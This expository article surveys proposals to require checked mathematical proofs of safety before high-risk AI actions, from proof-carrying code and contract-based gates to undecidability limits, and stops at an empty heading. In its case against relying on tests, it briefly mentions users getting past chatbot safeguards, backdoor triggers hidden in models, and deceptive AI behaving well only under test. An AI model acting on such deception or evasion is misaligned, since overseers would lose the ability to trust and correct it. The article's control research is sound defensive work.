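# Can Proof of Safety Be Required Before High-Risk Actions?

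## What is a requirement to prove an action safe before taking it?

An ex ante (Latin for "beforehand") proof requirement allows an action only after a program has checked a mathematical proof that the action's effects stay within stated limits. The person, company or AI system that wants to act must supply the proof. A mechanism called a gate checks the proof and blocks the action if the check fails. AI safety researchers gave the idea its present form in 2023, mainly as a way to keep control of AI systems more capable than their operators. The rule is not specific to AI, though, and could also govern a laboratory machine operated by a person.

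Societies mostly control dangerous activities by means other than proof. Testers try a system on a sample of cases and infer how it will behave on the rest. Monitoring a system while it runs allows someone to step in. AI agents are AI systems that take actions such as making payments or changing files. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guidance on these systems, advises companies to test agents before deployment, release them gradually and keep monitoring them, because nobody can anticipate every risk upfront.

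Liability applies later still, by making someone pay for harm already done. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, a proposal for binding AI agents to agreements, doubt that this is enough, because compensation cannot undo every harm and an AI agent is generally not a legal person. Even if the law gave an agent duties, that alone would not give it a reason to care about breaking them.

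Many people who want safety shown in advance do not mean mathematical proof. An explainer on the OECD's AI policy site says that "red lines", absolute prohibitions on certain AI behaviours, should require proof in advance, but the proof it describes is a mixture of safety engineering, testing and verification. The World Economic Forum (2025) counts registration, licensing and certification as ex ante regulation. Certification might in turn depend on an assurance case (also "safety case"), a structured argument supported by evidence. In his conference talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) said he meant "provable" in the sense that the laws of physics rule the harm out, not in the weaker sense of persuading a judge.

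### The three parts and the formal demand

The usual vocabulary comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which builds a guarantee from three components. A world model is a mathematical description of what an action can lead to. A safety specification defines, in the model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the action, or the system that chose it, meets the specification in the model. If the party that wants to act supplies its own proof, the verifier can be just a proof checker, a small program that confirms that each step follows the rules of logic.

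Ciliberto and his co-authors give a simple example. A family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip for at most 2,000 euros, fees included. The agent proposes to book the first night with the charge capped at 900 euros. The world model for the booking tool consists of one statement, that the charge will not exceed the cap whatever the hotel does. The specification is that total commitments never exceed 2,000 euros. Nothing has been committed yet, so the whole proof is that 0 + 900 is less than 2,000. If the agent then proposes a second night capped at 1,200 euros, the total could reach 2,100, so the statement it would have to prove is false and the gate blocks the booking.

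In general, let *s* be the recorded state of affairs before the action, *a* the action, *M*(*s*, *a*) the set of all courses of events that the world model allows after *a*, and φ the specification. The requirement demands a proof that

for every course of events τ in *M*(*s*, *a*), φ(τ) holds.

Because the proof must hold for every outcome the model allows, the model only has to include everything the hotel might charge, not predict what it will charge. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human beings in the same way, with the model listing a set of possible behaviours and the proof covering each of them. They want world models to be conservative, which means allowing at least everything that can really happen, and usually more. But each added possibility is one more case in which the specification must hold, so a more conservative model can make an action harder to prove safe. For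 example, if the model let hotels charge any amount, no booking would pass.

### How strong a guarantee

The strictest version requires proof of no violation. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a probability bound, which is a proved upper limit on the chance of violating the specification φ. The world model then assigns probabilities to courses of events, and the proof must show that the chance of violating φ is at most some agreed number ε, say one in a million, under every probability distribution the model allows. Where nobody can find a proof or define the harm formally, they would settle for an estimated bound, a computed figure that approaches a correct upper limit as computing time grows.

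A proved bound is valid at the moment of decision, whereas an estimate that converges eventually may still be far off after an hour of computing, when a decision is due. The paper's ranking of verifiers, from 0 to 10, reflects this difference. Methods that converge only in the limit sit at levels 6 and 7. Strong guarantees, according to the paper, need level 8 or above, where a finite run of the verifier can show how much it has left uncovered. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines guaranteed safety more narrowly, as covering systems that meet their specification for certain or with a guaranteed probability, and doesn't mention estimates. When someone calls a system "provably safe", it is worth finding out which of these they mean.

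### One action or a whole system

A second ambiguity is whether the proof covers a single action or a whole policy. The formal definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* applies to a policy, a rule that selects an action for each possible history of observations and earlier actions. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. For a large neural network, the verification must cover every situation the network might encounter.

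Proving one proposed action safe is a smaller job than proving the whole AI system safe. The proof doesn't need to cover how the system arrived at the proposal, so it can be used even if the system is opaque or hostile. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a car. It is easy to say that a crash is unacceptable, but much harder to list every situation in which braking or steering would lead to one. They therefore ask for a proof with each action, an approach they take from proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof of its own safety. Dalrymple and colleagues allow either kind of proof, and their architecture also includes a gate that checks the AI's output. They model the world and leave the AI opaque because the world may be the simpler of the two, much as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays it well. They concede that this is an empirical question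 and that the answer may vary by domain.

Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. The budget example avoids this only because the recorded state includes earlier spending. If the contract had limited each payment but kept no running total, the agent could have spent any amount through small payments. Similarly, a buyer who splits a dangerous DNA sequence between two suppliers might pass both suppliers' gates, unless the suppliers share records and the model covers combined orders.

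### Origins, and the case against relying on tests

The best-known statement of the proposal is *Provably safe systems*, a manifesto by Tegmark and Omohundro (2023). It starts from a bioterrorism scenario in which a group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA, and releases the result from drones. Tegmark and Omohundro would require a proof at every stage. Design software would release only molecules with a proof of safety, chips would run only certified AI programs, and neither DNA synthesizers nor drones would operate without a proof. Secure hardware inside each device would check the proofs, under what they call a "provable contract". They would begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

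They compare this with drug approval, where a company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a medicine, except that hardware would enforce the requirement. The comparison is loose because the evidence in drug approval comes largely from clinical trials, which are tests rather than proofs.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged in 2023 that fully automatic proof-finding for software did not yet exist. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that the success rate of automatic program verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. This progress makes proofs easier to produce, but it does little to help build a world model of a virus or a crowd.

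*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* followed in 2024 with seventeen authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and, as joint lead author, David Dalrymple of ARIA, a British research funding agency. It focuses less on locks on individual machines and more on who bears the burden of proof. Aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices already have to meet strict safety standards, and the paper argues that AI systems that are as dangerous should face standards at least as strict. Above some threshold of risk or capability, it holds, the developer should have to demonstrate safety. In a statement published on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Russell likewise said that developers should have to show regulators rigorously that a system is safe before releasing it. He was referring to the release of systems, but a requirement to prove safety in advance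 can also apply to single actions.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that more testing is not enough, because a search for failures can miss them. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got round its safeguards within a day of release. Someone could also plant a hidden trigger in a model that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing what to look for. Conditions also change after the test. If human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars, a million safe miles are weaker evidence about the next million. A deceptive AI system might recognise the test and behave well for its duration. These problems are worse when there is an attacker, who needs only one dangerous input that the testers missed. Tegmark and Omohundro add that an adversary can fabricate evidence but not a valid proof of a false theorem.

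I would not put every item on this list at the same weight.

 

The argument from adversaries is the strongest, and the argument from history is the weakest. Dalrymple and colleagues write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for having a theory, but bridge engineers reached that rate by calculation, without proving that no bridge could fall.

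More recent doubts about testing also raise a problem for proof. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the benchmarks. A regulator who cannot measure the danger has reason to distrust a passed test, but will also struggle to write the safety specification that a proof requires.

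### Which actions count as high-risk, and who decides

Nobody proposes a proof for every action, so the rule must specify which actions need one. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists financial transfers, infrastructure changes, software deployments, disclosures of information and the control of physical devices. IMDA instead uses factors, including how much error the setting tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse the change.

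In one of IMDA's case studies, the automation company Dayos applied these factors to IT support tickets, scoring each type by the severity of a mistake, its reversibility, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and is barred from the remaining 10%, which include security changes. If anyone could produce the proofs, a proof requirement would be less strict than this ban.

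High-risk actions may be a small share of what AI agents do. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude rated 998,481 actions taken through the company's public interface, and only 0.8% (roughly 8,000) appeared irreversible. This figure is a rough guide at best, because a model did the rating, some of the actions may have been simulations, and each was rated in isolation. Irreversibility is also a crude measure of danger, since an email to a customer counts as irreversible and most such emails matter very little.

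Sorting actions by their real consequences would require predicting them, which is the world model's function. In practice, people sort actions by type, as Dayos did, and a high-risk action misclassified as low-risk skips the proof requirement.

Proposals differ widely on who draws the boundary. IMDA leaves it to the organisation that deploys the agent, and lets users add their own limits. In the travel example, the two contracting parties decide, which protects the family and the agency but not third parties they did not mention. Dalrymple and colleagues want "collective deliberation" to set the acceptable level of risk for society. That suits a DNA synthesizer better than a private contract would, since the people at risk are not customers. But it depends on an agreement that does not exist yet. The World Economic Forum reports that much work remains on which red lines are suitable and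 how to define them.

### A proof concerns a model, and harm happens in the world

Suppose the hotel in the example charges a local tax that the booking tool's description left out, and the family pays 2,050 euros in total. They have exceeded the budget even though every proof was valid. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on AI agents that run computer networks, lists other ways this can happen even when the gate is sound, meaning that it never passes an action that violates the specification in the world model. The model may omit part of the network's state, the evidence may be out of date, the checker may have a defect, or the equipment may fail to carry out the command. Wu and colleagues likewise state that they do not guarantee that the evidence is true or the outcome correct. The specification can also be wrong, and as Ciliberto and colleagues note, enforcing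 a contract's clauses cannot fix an agreement that has the wrong terms.

To the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. This is true, and it is a reason to write models down, but it does not show that a proof should be a condition of acting. They also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That may show that the AI can have such a model, but a proof requirement needs one that people can inspect, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate.

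Their remaining reply is to include the model's chance of error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved over *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is 0.001 and *n* is 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%. The proof cannot establish ε, so someone has to estimate it by comparing the model with the world, which means the guarantee again depends on testing.

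## How would a gate check a proof for each action?

In such a gate, whoever proposes an action must prove it safe, and the gate only checks the proof. This division of labour comes from work on operating systems in the 1990s. An application sometimes needs to run its own code inside the kernel, the core program that controls the machine, where one stray write to memory can crash the whole system. Existing protections mostly slowed the code down, for example by interpreting it line by line. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) proposed giving the hard part, proving the code safe, to the programmer. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, and the programmer sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof and, if it is correct, runs the program at full speed with no further checks.

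The kernel works out for itself what the program's author must prove. It reads the program instruction by instruction and computes a formula which, if true, guarantees that the program keeps to the policy. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) gives the example of a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word, and a program may overwrite the data word only if the tag is not zero. For each write instruction, the kernel adds to the formula the condition that the write is allowed. The author can prove that condition only if the program tests the tag first. If someone changes the program after the proof is written, the kernel computes a different formula, and the old proof fits the new formula only if the changed program is also safe.

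Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Each filter's proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters ran about ten times faster than equivalents in the interpreted language then in use. A simple theorem prover found all the proofs automatically, but the filters contained no loops, which made the task easier. Necula and Lee named automatic proof-finding as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

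Ciliberto and colleagues ask for a new proof with every action because an AI agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, and its circumstances can change between steps, as when prices move or new mail arrives. A packet filter needs only one proof for all its runs because it never changes.

### From contract to obligation

Their gate, called the Airlock, holds the agent in a sealed environment where it can affect the outside world only through a fixed list of tools, such as one that books a hotel and one that sends a passport. Every tool comes with a model listing the states that could arise while it runs. These must include states halfway through a call and after a failed call, as well as changes unrelated to the tool, such as a hotel cancelling an earlier booking. Together, these tool models make up the world model.

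The contract's clauses are the safety specification. Besides setting a 2,000-euro budget, the travel contract allows the passport to be sent only to the designated consulate and requires every booked hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. A formula can't determine whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties agree in advance on an "expert", which can be an AI model with fixed instructions, and treat its recorded verdict as true.

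A tool call then goes through these steps:

1. The gate reads the current state and shows the agent the part that the contract lets it see, called the view.
2. The agent picks a tool and its inputs, for instance a hotel, a night and a maximum price. It writes a proof that the call is safe, or has a separate proving program write one.
3. The gate works out for itself what the proof must establish, using the clauses, the tool model and the view. This statement is the obligation. If the agent could supply the statement, it might submit a perfectly valid proof of something irrelevant.
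4. A proof checker goes through the proof line by line.
5. If the proof is valid, the gate runs exactly that call, once, and records the result. If not, nothing runs, and the agent receives an error message.

In the notation used earlier, with *M*(*s*, *a*) now standing for the states that the tool model allows during action *a*, the obligation is that

for every state *s* that matches the view and satisfies the clauses, *M*(*s*, *a*) is not empty, and every state in it satisfies the clauses.

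The words "not empty" are needed because "every outcome is safe" is trivially true when the model covers no outcome for some input. Without them, the gate would pass such a call with no information about what the call would do.

### A second booking, in numbers

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the process with an agent that works for the travel agency. It first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The expert has not rated the hotel, so the obligation is false and the gate refuses. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same 5 because the contract fixes the first verdict. It then finds the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, and books the first night for up to 900 euros. The gate cannot detect the conflict of interest, but it can block the Belvedere booking without doing so.

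With 900 euros committed, a new booking with its charge capped at *q* must satisfy

900 + *q* ≤ 2,000,

so *q* can be at most 1,100. This treats the cap as a true maximum, fees included. Some payment providers let a charge exceed its cap by a tolerance, and then the gate must count the tolerance as well. Suppose it is 30 euros. The condition becomes 900 + *q* + 30 ≤ 2,000. A second night capped at 500 euros passes, because the total can reach only 1,430. One capped at 1,080 fails, because the total could reach 2,010.

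Hidden information makes the condition stricter. In the travel contract, the agent can see all the records except the contents of the passport, so it has the exact committed total, 900 euros. Suppose the view showed only that the total was between 900 and 1,000. The proof would have to hold for a total of 1,000, which limits the next cap to 970 euros. The gate would refuse a booking capped at 1,050, even though the real total could not have gone above 1,980. The agent would need a cheaper hotel or a contract that let it see more.

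The state may also change while the agent is writing its proof. Between the agent's calls, the gate runs short control steps in which it takes a new reading and intervenes if necessary. Each request specifies how many of these steps may pass before the call runs, and the proof must hold for every state they could lead to. Allowing more steps gives the agent more time but also more cases to prove. The hotel budget is easy in this respect because only the gate can add to the committed total.

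A simpler gate could apply a fixed rule, such as a cap of 600 euros a night. Three nights would then cost at most 1,800, so the rule is sound. But it would reject a first night at 900 followed by two at 500, which comes to 1,900 and is within the budget. The rule is therefore not complete, meaning it doesn't pass every action that satisfies the specification in the world model. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no sound rule that uses the same view and models can pass a call whose obligation is false, so their obligation is as permissive as a sound rule can be. In practice the agent also has to find the proof, and some true obligations may have no proof, as the next section discusses.

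### What the theorems promise

By the compliance theorem, the recorded state satisfies the clauses at every instant from the contract's start to its close, even in the middle of a call, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The argument is by induction. The gate starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses. Every later operation is either a tool call, which needs a checked proof, or a control step, which the designers proved safe in advance. If the clauses hold when an operation begins, they hold until it ends, which is when the next one begins.

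But a family cares about its money, not the gate's records, so the world-safety theorem adds two conditions. Fidelity means the recorded state still describes the world accurately while actions run. Adequacy means that meeting the formal limits is enough to provide the safety people intended. If both hold along with the earlier conditions, the intended protection holds in the world at every instant until the contract closes.

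The payment records show how the two conditions work. Each payment involves three amounts: what the hotel has actually charged, the limit that the payment provider has issued, and what the gate has reserved in its ledger. The description is true as long as

charged ≤ issued limit ≤ reserved.

Across all payments, the total charged is at most the total reserved, and the clause keeps the total reserved at or below 2,000 euros. The gate can keep reservations within 2,000 euros by itself. It enters each reservation before it sends the payment instruction, and it never deletes one. If it waited for the receipt, the hotel could take money that the ledger had not yet counted. Keeping charges within the reserved amounts depends on the provider refusing any charge above that payment's limit, which no proof about the gate can guarantee.

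The unlisted local tax that took the family to 2,050 euros could break either fidelity or adequacy. If the hotel adds the tax to the card payment and the provider lets it through above the limit, the ledger is no longer accurate, so fidelity fails. If the family pays the tax in cash at the front desk, the ledger still records the card payments correctly, but adequacy fails because limiting card payments was not enough to limit the cost of the trip.

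Neither theorem guarantees that the trip gets booked. If the agent never finds a proof, it does nothing, and the clauses still hold. The gate holds the agency's 300-euro fee and releases it when the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa has been granted. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass first, the gate closes the contract and refunds the fee.

### What a proof can establish, and what someone must answer for

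The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean anything. Ciliberto and colleagues divide theirs into six assumptions for the world-safety theorem, plus a seventh, isolation, which makes the result apply to any agent. A proof can support part of each assumption.

| Assumption | What has to be true | What a proof can establish | What needs evidence or a responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
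| Checker | It accepts only valid proofs | That its algorithm follows the rules of the logic | That the installed program and the computer work as described |
| Coverage | The tool models include everything that can happen during a call | That the gate's own routines stay within the models | How hotels, payment providers and other outside services behave |
| Control | The gate's own steps preserve the clauses | All of it, once and in advance, if the models are right | Whether the models are right |
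| Execution | The gate runs as designed, and runs the call that it checked | Properties of the gate's code | The host machine, its operator and its timing |
| Fidelity | The recorded state stays true of the world | That the gate's way of keeping records preserves the match | That outside services keep to their limits and commitments |
| Adequacy | Meeting the clauses is enough for the intended safety | That the clauses imply a written definition of safety | That the definition is what people meant |
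| Isolation | The agent can act only through the gate | Properties of the sealed environment, in a formal model of it | How the operator has configured the real machine |

A proof can cover the control assumption more fully than the others. Suppose an agent runs computing jobs in a data centre on a budget of 1,000 euros, and the jobs cost 60 euros an hour and can take half an hour to stop. The clause must keep 30 euros in reserve, because the bill keeps rising during the shutdown. If the gate checks the bill every 15 minutes, it can safely wait for the next check only if the bill is at most 955 euros, because the wait and the shutdown could together add 45. If the bill is 960, the gate stops the jobs, and the final bill is at most 990. The designers can do this arithmetic before any agent arrives, but it relies on the figures for the price and the shutdown time.

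A gate can guard against a faulty checker by requiring several independently written checkers to accept the same proof, so that only one of them has to be correct. Execution is harder to prove safe because it involves a running system, but parts of it are easy to test. *From Intent to Execution Grant* describes a small reference program in which each approval applies to one exact action and works only once. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same approval at the same time, and exactly one succeeded. The test kept its data in the computer's memory, so it shows that the design can run but gives much less evidence of how it would work in a bank's systems.

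Whether fidelity holds depends on what a record is supposed to mean. If the hotel cancels a booking, a record that the booking service issued a confirmation remains true, but a record that the room is being held becomes false. A digital signature can show who sent the confirmation, but not that the hotel will honour it. If the family wants a bed for the night, somebody has to be responsible for the hotel's promise. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest treating a confirmation as valid until a stated expiry date, with the hotel responsible for holding the room until then.

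A computer can check only part of a contract's adequacy. It can verify that the clauses imply some written definition of safety, but not that the definition matches what the parties had in mind. For example, a contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates or destinations to match, so an agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues propose using AI systems to search for such cases before anyone signs, by generating trips that meet the contract and asking the family whether they would want them. This should catch many mistakes, but the search can never prove that none are left.

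They organise the argument as an assurance case. Each condition gets one or more of four labels: someone has proved it, a named party is responsible for it, testing or monitoring reduces the risk, or the parties accept the risk. The labels show which conditions nobody has dealt with. A payment provider's signature on the contract gives the family someone to claim against, but it is not evidence that the provider's software enforces the limit. Ciliberto and colleagues make the same point.

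Writing these models for every new contract would take a lot of work, so the models and proofs for each service come in reusable modules. Someone can verify a payment module once and use it under many budgets. Combining modules also requires checking that one service's activity doesn't violate another module's assumptions. For example, a hotel may charge for the first night while the agent is booking the second, so the payment module must allow for charges at any moment.

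Ciliberto and colleagues have written the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and have published the code. This is strong evidence that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but no evidence that a real booking service satisfies those assumptions. The travel session is an illustration with sketched proofs, and they have not evaluated the system in practical use. They say an evaluation should measure whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents can find the proofs in time, and what resources the whole system requires. It should also count completed tasks, since a gate could prevent every unsafe action by refusing all actions.

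### Checks that establish less

Other designs use the word "proof" for something weaker. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) uses it for a signed, tamper-protected record from which an auditor can replay what an agent did and confirm that each step had permission. The system also has a gateway that allows or denies each action beforehand, but it checks whether the action falls within the agent's permissions, not whether every possible result would be acceptable. For example, if a rule permits bookings, the record of a booking would be valid even if the hotel overcharged.

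*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, by Benlong Wu, Weiming Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a closer example. The agent submits each action in a fixed format instead of writing a proof, and a simple translation program turns the action into a formula. The gate combines this formula with the safety rules, called axioms, and a description of the current state. It passes everything to a solver, a program that searches for values that make all of the statements true at once. The action runs if the solver finds such values, and the gate blocks it if the solver proves that none exist.

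The main example is an agent that may transfer at most 500 units of money a day. Suppose it has already sent 450 and proposes to send another 100. The new total would have to be both 550 and no more than 500, which is impossible, so the gate blocks the transfer. A transfer of 40 would bring the total to 490, so the gate allows it.

The solver here shows only that the rules hold in at least one outcome of the action (consistency), but a proof must show that they hold in every outcome (entailment).

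For the bank transfer, the two tests give the same answer. The amount already sent and the amount proposed determine the new total, so there is only one outcome to consider. The safety theorem in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* also assumes that each action leads from a given state to exactly one next state.

The tests can give different results when the model leaves something open. Suppose the family has committed 900 euros and the agent proposes a booking that will cost between 1,050 and 1,200 euros, depending on fees that the hotel sets later. The consistency test lets the solver choose the fees, so it can assume a cost of 1,050. The total is then 1,950, which is within the budget, and the gate allows the booking. But the hotel actually sets the fees, and if they bring the cost to 1,200, the family will have committed 2,100 euros, which is over budget.

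The same solver can carry out the stronger test if the designers have it search for an outcome of the action that breaks the rules. They would run the action only if no such outcome exists. For the hotel booking, the solver would return the fee that leads to 2,100 euros, so the agent could also see what is wrong with the proposal. The designers would need to check separately that the model allows at least one outcome, for the same reason that Ciliberto and colleagues require a non-empty set of outcomes.

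With that change, the solver-based gate would be attractive for simple rules. In tests by Benlong Wu and colleagues, it decided in an average of 0.44 milliseconds, counting only the solver's own work, while an AI model acting as judge took about 15 seconds. The gate classified every transfer sequence correctly for the five AI models that produced valid runs. The tests used a few constructed scenarios, which the researchers describe as illustrations, not a statistical benchmark.

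They prefer this arrangement to proof-carrying code partly because a proof written by an AI model might not correspond to the action that actually runs. The Airlock addresses this by deriving the obligation from the requested call itself. The remaining difference is whether the gate or the agent searches for the proof. If the gate runs a solver, the agent doesn't have to write proofs, but the trusted base then includes the solver, which is a much larger program than a proof checker. The rules must also be simple enough for the solver to decide every case. If the agent supplies the proof, the clauses can be any precise statements, and the gate only has to check the proof.

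## Can an action be safe when no proof of its safety exists?

Yes, so a gate that demands proof will block some harmless actions. How much this matters depends on why the proof is missing. "No proof exists" can mean at least five things:

- No general method can decide, for every possible action, whether it is safe.
- The action is safe, but this does not follow from the axioms that the gate accepts.
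- A proof exists, but it is too long or too hard to find before the action is due.
- The action is safe in reality, but a conservative world model allows an impossible event in which it does harm. The statement that the agent would have to prove is then false.
- Nobody can write the statement down, because nobody has a mathematical definition of the harm.

Logicians long ago proved limits on what general methods and fixed axioms can do, and several papers on AI safety build on their theorems. If proof were required, lack of time, crude models and undefined harms would probably stop far more actions than these limits would.

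### Why no method can decide every case

Suppose an action runs a program P on an isolated computer and opens a valve that releases poison gas if P ever finishes. P itself does nothing harmful, so the action is safe if and only if P runs forever. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used an action of this form in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* to argue that nobody can fully control a machine far more intelligent than people.

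Suppose a gate is sound, complete and always gives an answer. If it passes the action, soundness means that P never halts (finishes). If it refuses, completeness means that the action is unsafe, so P halts. Anyone could then use the gate to find out whether any given program halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a second program that gets a prediction about itself and does the opposite. The second program would loop forever if the prediction was "halts" and stop if it was "runs forever", so the prediction would be wrong either way.

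Therefore, no gate can be sound, be complete and always answer. Requiring proof means requiring soundness, and a gate that never answers is of little use, so designers must give up completeness. Every sound gate that always answers refuses infinitely many safe actions. If it refused only finitely many, an engineer could add them to the gate as a list of exceptions and obtain the perfect gate that Turing ruled out.

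Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result beyond halting. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no method can decide for every program whether it has that property. The proof uses the same device, a program that first runs P and, if P halts, behaves like some program with the property. The theorem covers only the outputs that a program gives for its inputs, but harm can happen while the program runs, so *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) derives the result for harm directly from halting.

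Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. A gate can easily check whether a program contains an instruction to open the valve. It can also check whether an attached file is a valid proof, so a gate that only checks proofs always reaches an answer.

None of this shows that any particular action cannot be proved safe. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, compares the situation to mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement.

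### Safe actions that the axioms cannot prove safe

Even if a gate let the agent search for a proof for an unlimited time, some safe actions would still have no proof. The gate has to accept a fixed set of axioms and rules of logic, called *T*. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that *T* cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent (never proves a contradiction), includes basic arithmetic and has proofs that a program can check.

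Suppose P checks every possible proof in *T*, one after another, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If *T* is consistent, P never halts, the valve stays shut, and the action is safe. But a proof in *T* that the action is safe would amount to a proof in *T* that *T* is consistent. Gödel showed that no such proof exists if *T* is consistent, so more time or intelligence won't help find one.

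The gate's designers could add "*T* is consistent" as a new axiom. The larger system can prove this action safe, but it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove a similar program safe. The designers also have to choose the axioms before they see the action. Kang and Kim require this for any guarantee, because an applicant who could choose the axioms afterwards could prove anything.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes how to build, for any sound gate, a safe program that the gate can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and does harm if it finds one. A sound gate never certifies a harmful program, so no certificate exists, and the program searches forever without doing harm. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, and each was less than 1,000 characters longer than its checker.

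*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) likewise concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all valid behaviours, and recommends a separate proof for each case. The gate then doesn't have to search for proofs, but its axioms remain fixed, so Pérez-Acle's program still gets no certificate.

These results count against one argument for requiring proof. Tegmark and Omohundro say that if a system has no proof of safety, malicious AI will very likely find and exploit its vulnerabilities. But the program that searches for a contradiction in *T* has no vulnerability, even though it can't be proved safe in *T*. Their claim is a prudent working assumption for ordinary software, where a missing proof may well point to a real bug, but it doesn't follow from logic.

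The travel agent's bookings from the earlier example don't raise the problem of safe actions whose safety can't be proved. The claim that 900 + *q* is at most 2,000 uses only addition and comparison. As Gumbau Mezquita notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), Alfred Tarski found a method that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison.

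Pérez-Acle studied programs that nobody had designed to be hard to verify. For a toy machine with one forbidden instruction, sound methods settled whether the program was safe for 98.2% of all 483,641 programs up to four instructions long. In a separate sample of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but running it for 128 steps missed none of those whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could determine. These results suggest that undecidability rarely prevents verification unless a program is designed to cause it, but random programs on a toy machine are a poor guide to what an AI agent would submit, and a hostile agent would delay its unsafe action until after the last step tested.

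### Proofs that nobody finds in time

Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upward, in order, and opens the valve if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Running the program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10^18, but nobody had proved the conjecture when Pérez-Acle was writing in November 2026. A gate that receives no proof cannot distinguish between three possibilities: the conjecture is false, it is true but unprovable from the usual axioms, or it has a proof that nobody has found.

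The gate also cannot calculate how long it must search for a proof before it can safely give up. Suppose a formula could take any statement and give an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. A program could then try every proof up to that length and find out whether the statement was provable. This would again solve the halting problem, so no such formula exists.

A better AI prover does not change this. Kang and Kim consider any program that proposes candidate proofs, together with any computable rule for when to give up. However good the proposals are, the program wrongly gives up on infinitely many provable statements. An AI prover's failure to find a proof does not show that none exists, though AI provers can find more proofs in a given time, which may matter a great deal in practice.

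The symbols in Kang and Kim's title distinguish two kinds of claim. "This statement has a proof" (Σ₁) is a claim that something exists, so one example is enough to establish it. "This program never does harm" (Π₁) is a claim about every case, so passing tests can't establish it unless the tests are known to cover every case.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a list could be complete, because a program could examine every state the machine can reach. But a panel with 300 two-way switches has 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90. A computer that checked a billion billion states a second would need about 2 × 10^72 seconds, compared with roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds since the Big Bang. Each extra switch doubles the number of states, and computer scientists call this growth state explosion.

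A proof can avoid the count by using an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no step can break. Suppose at most ten of the 300 switches may be on at once. All are off at the start, and the controller changes one switch at a time, turning one on only if fewer than ten are on. Each step keeps the total at ten or below, so the limit always holds. This argument covers all the reachable states without listing them. It works because the controller follows a simple rule. If 300 people operated the switches without coordinating, the invariant would be false.

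Another option is to ask only about a limited period, such as whether the valve opens within an hour. A gate can always answer this by simulating the program for an hour. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts before the hour is up. A much faster checker must sometimes be wrong or give no answer. The guarantee also covers only that hour, so a valve that opens after 61 minutes would satisfy it.

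### Statements that are false only in the model

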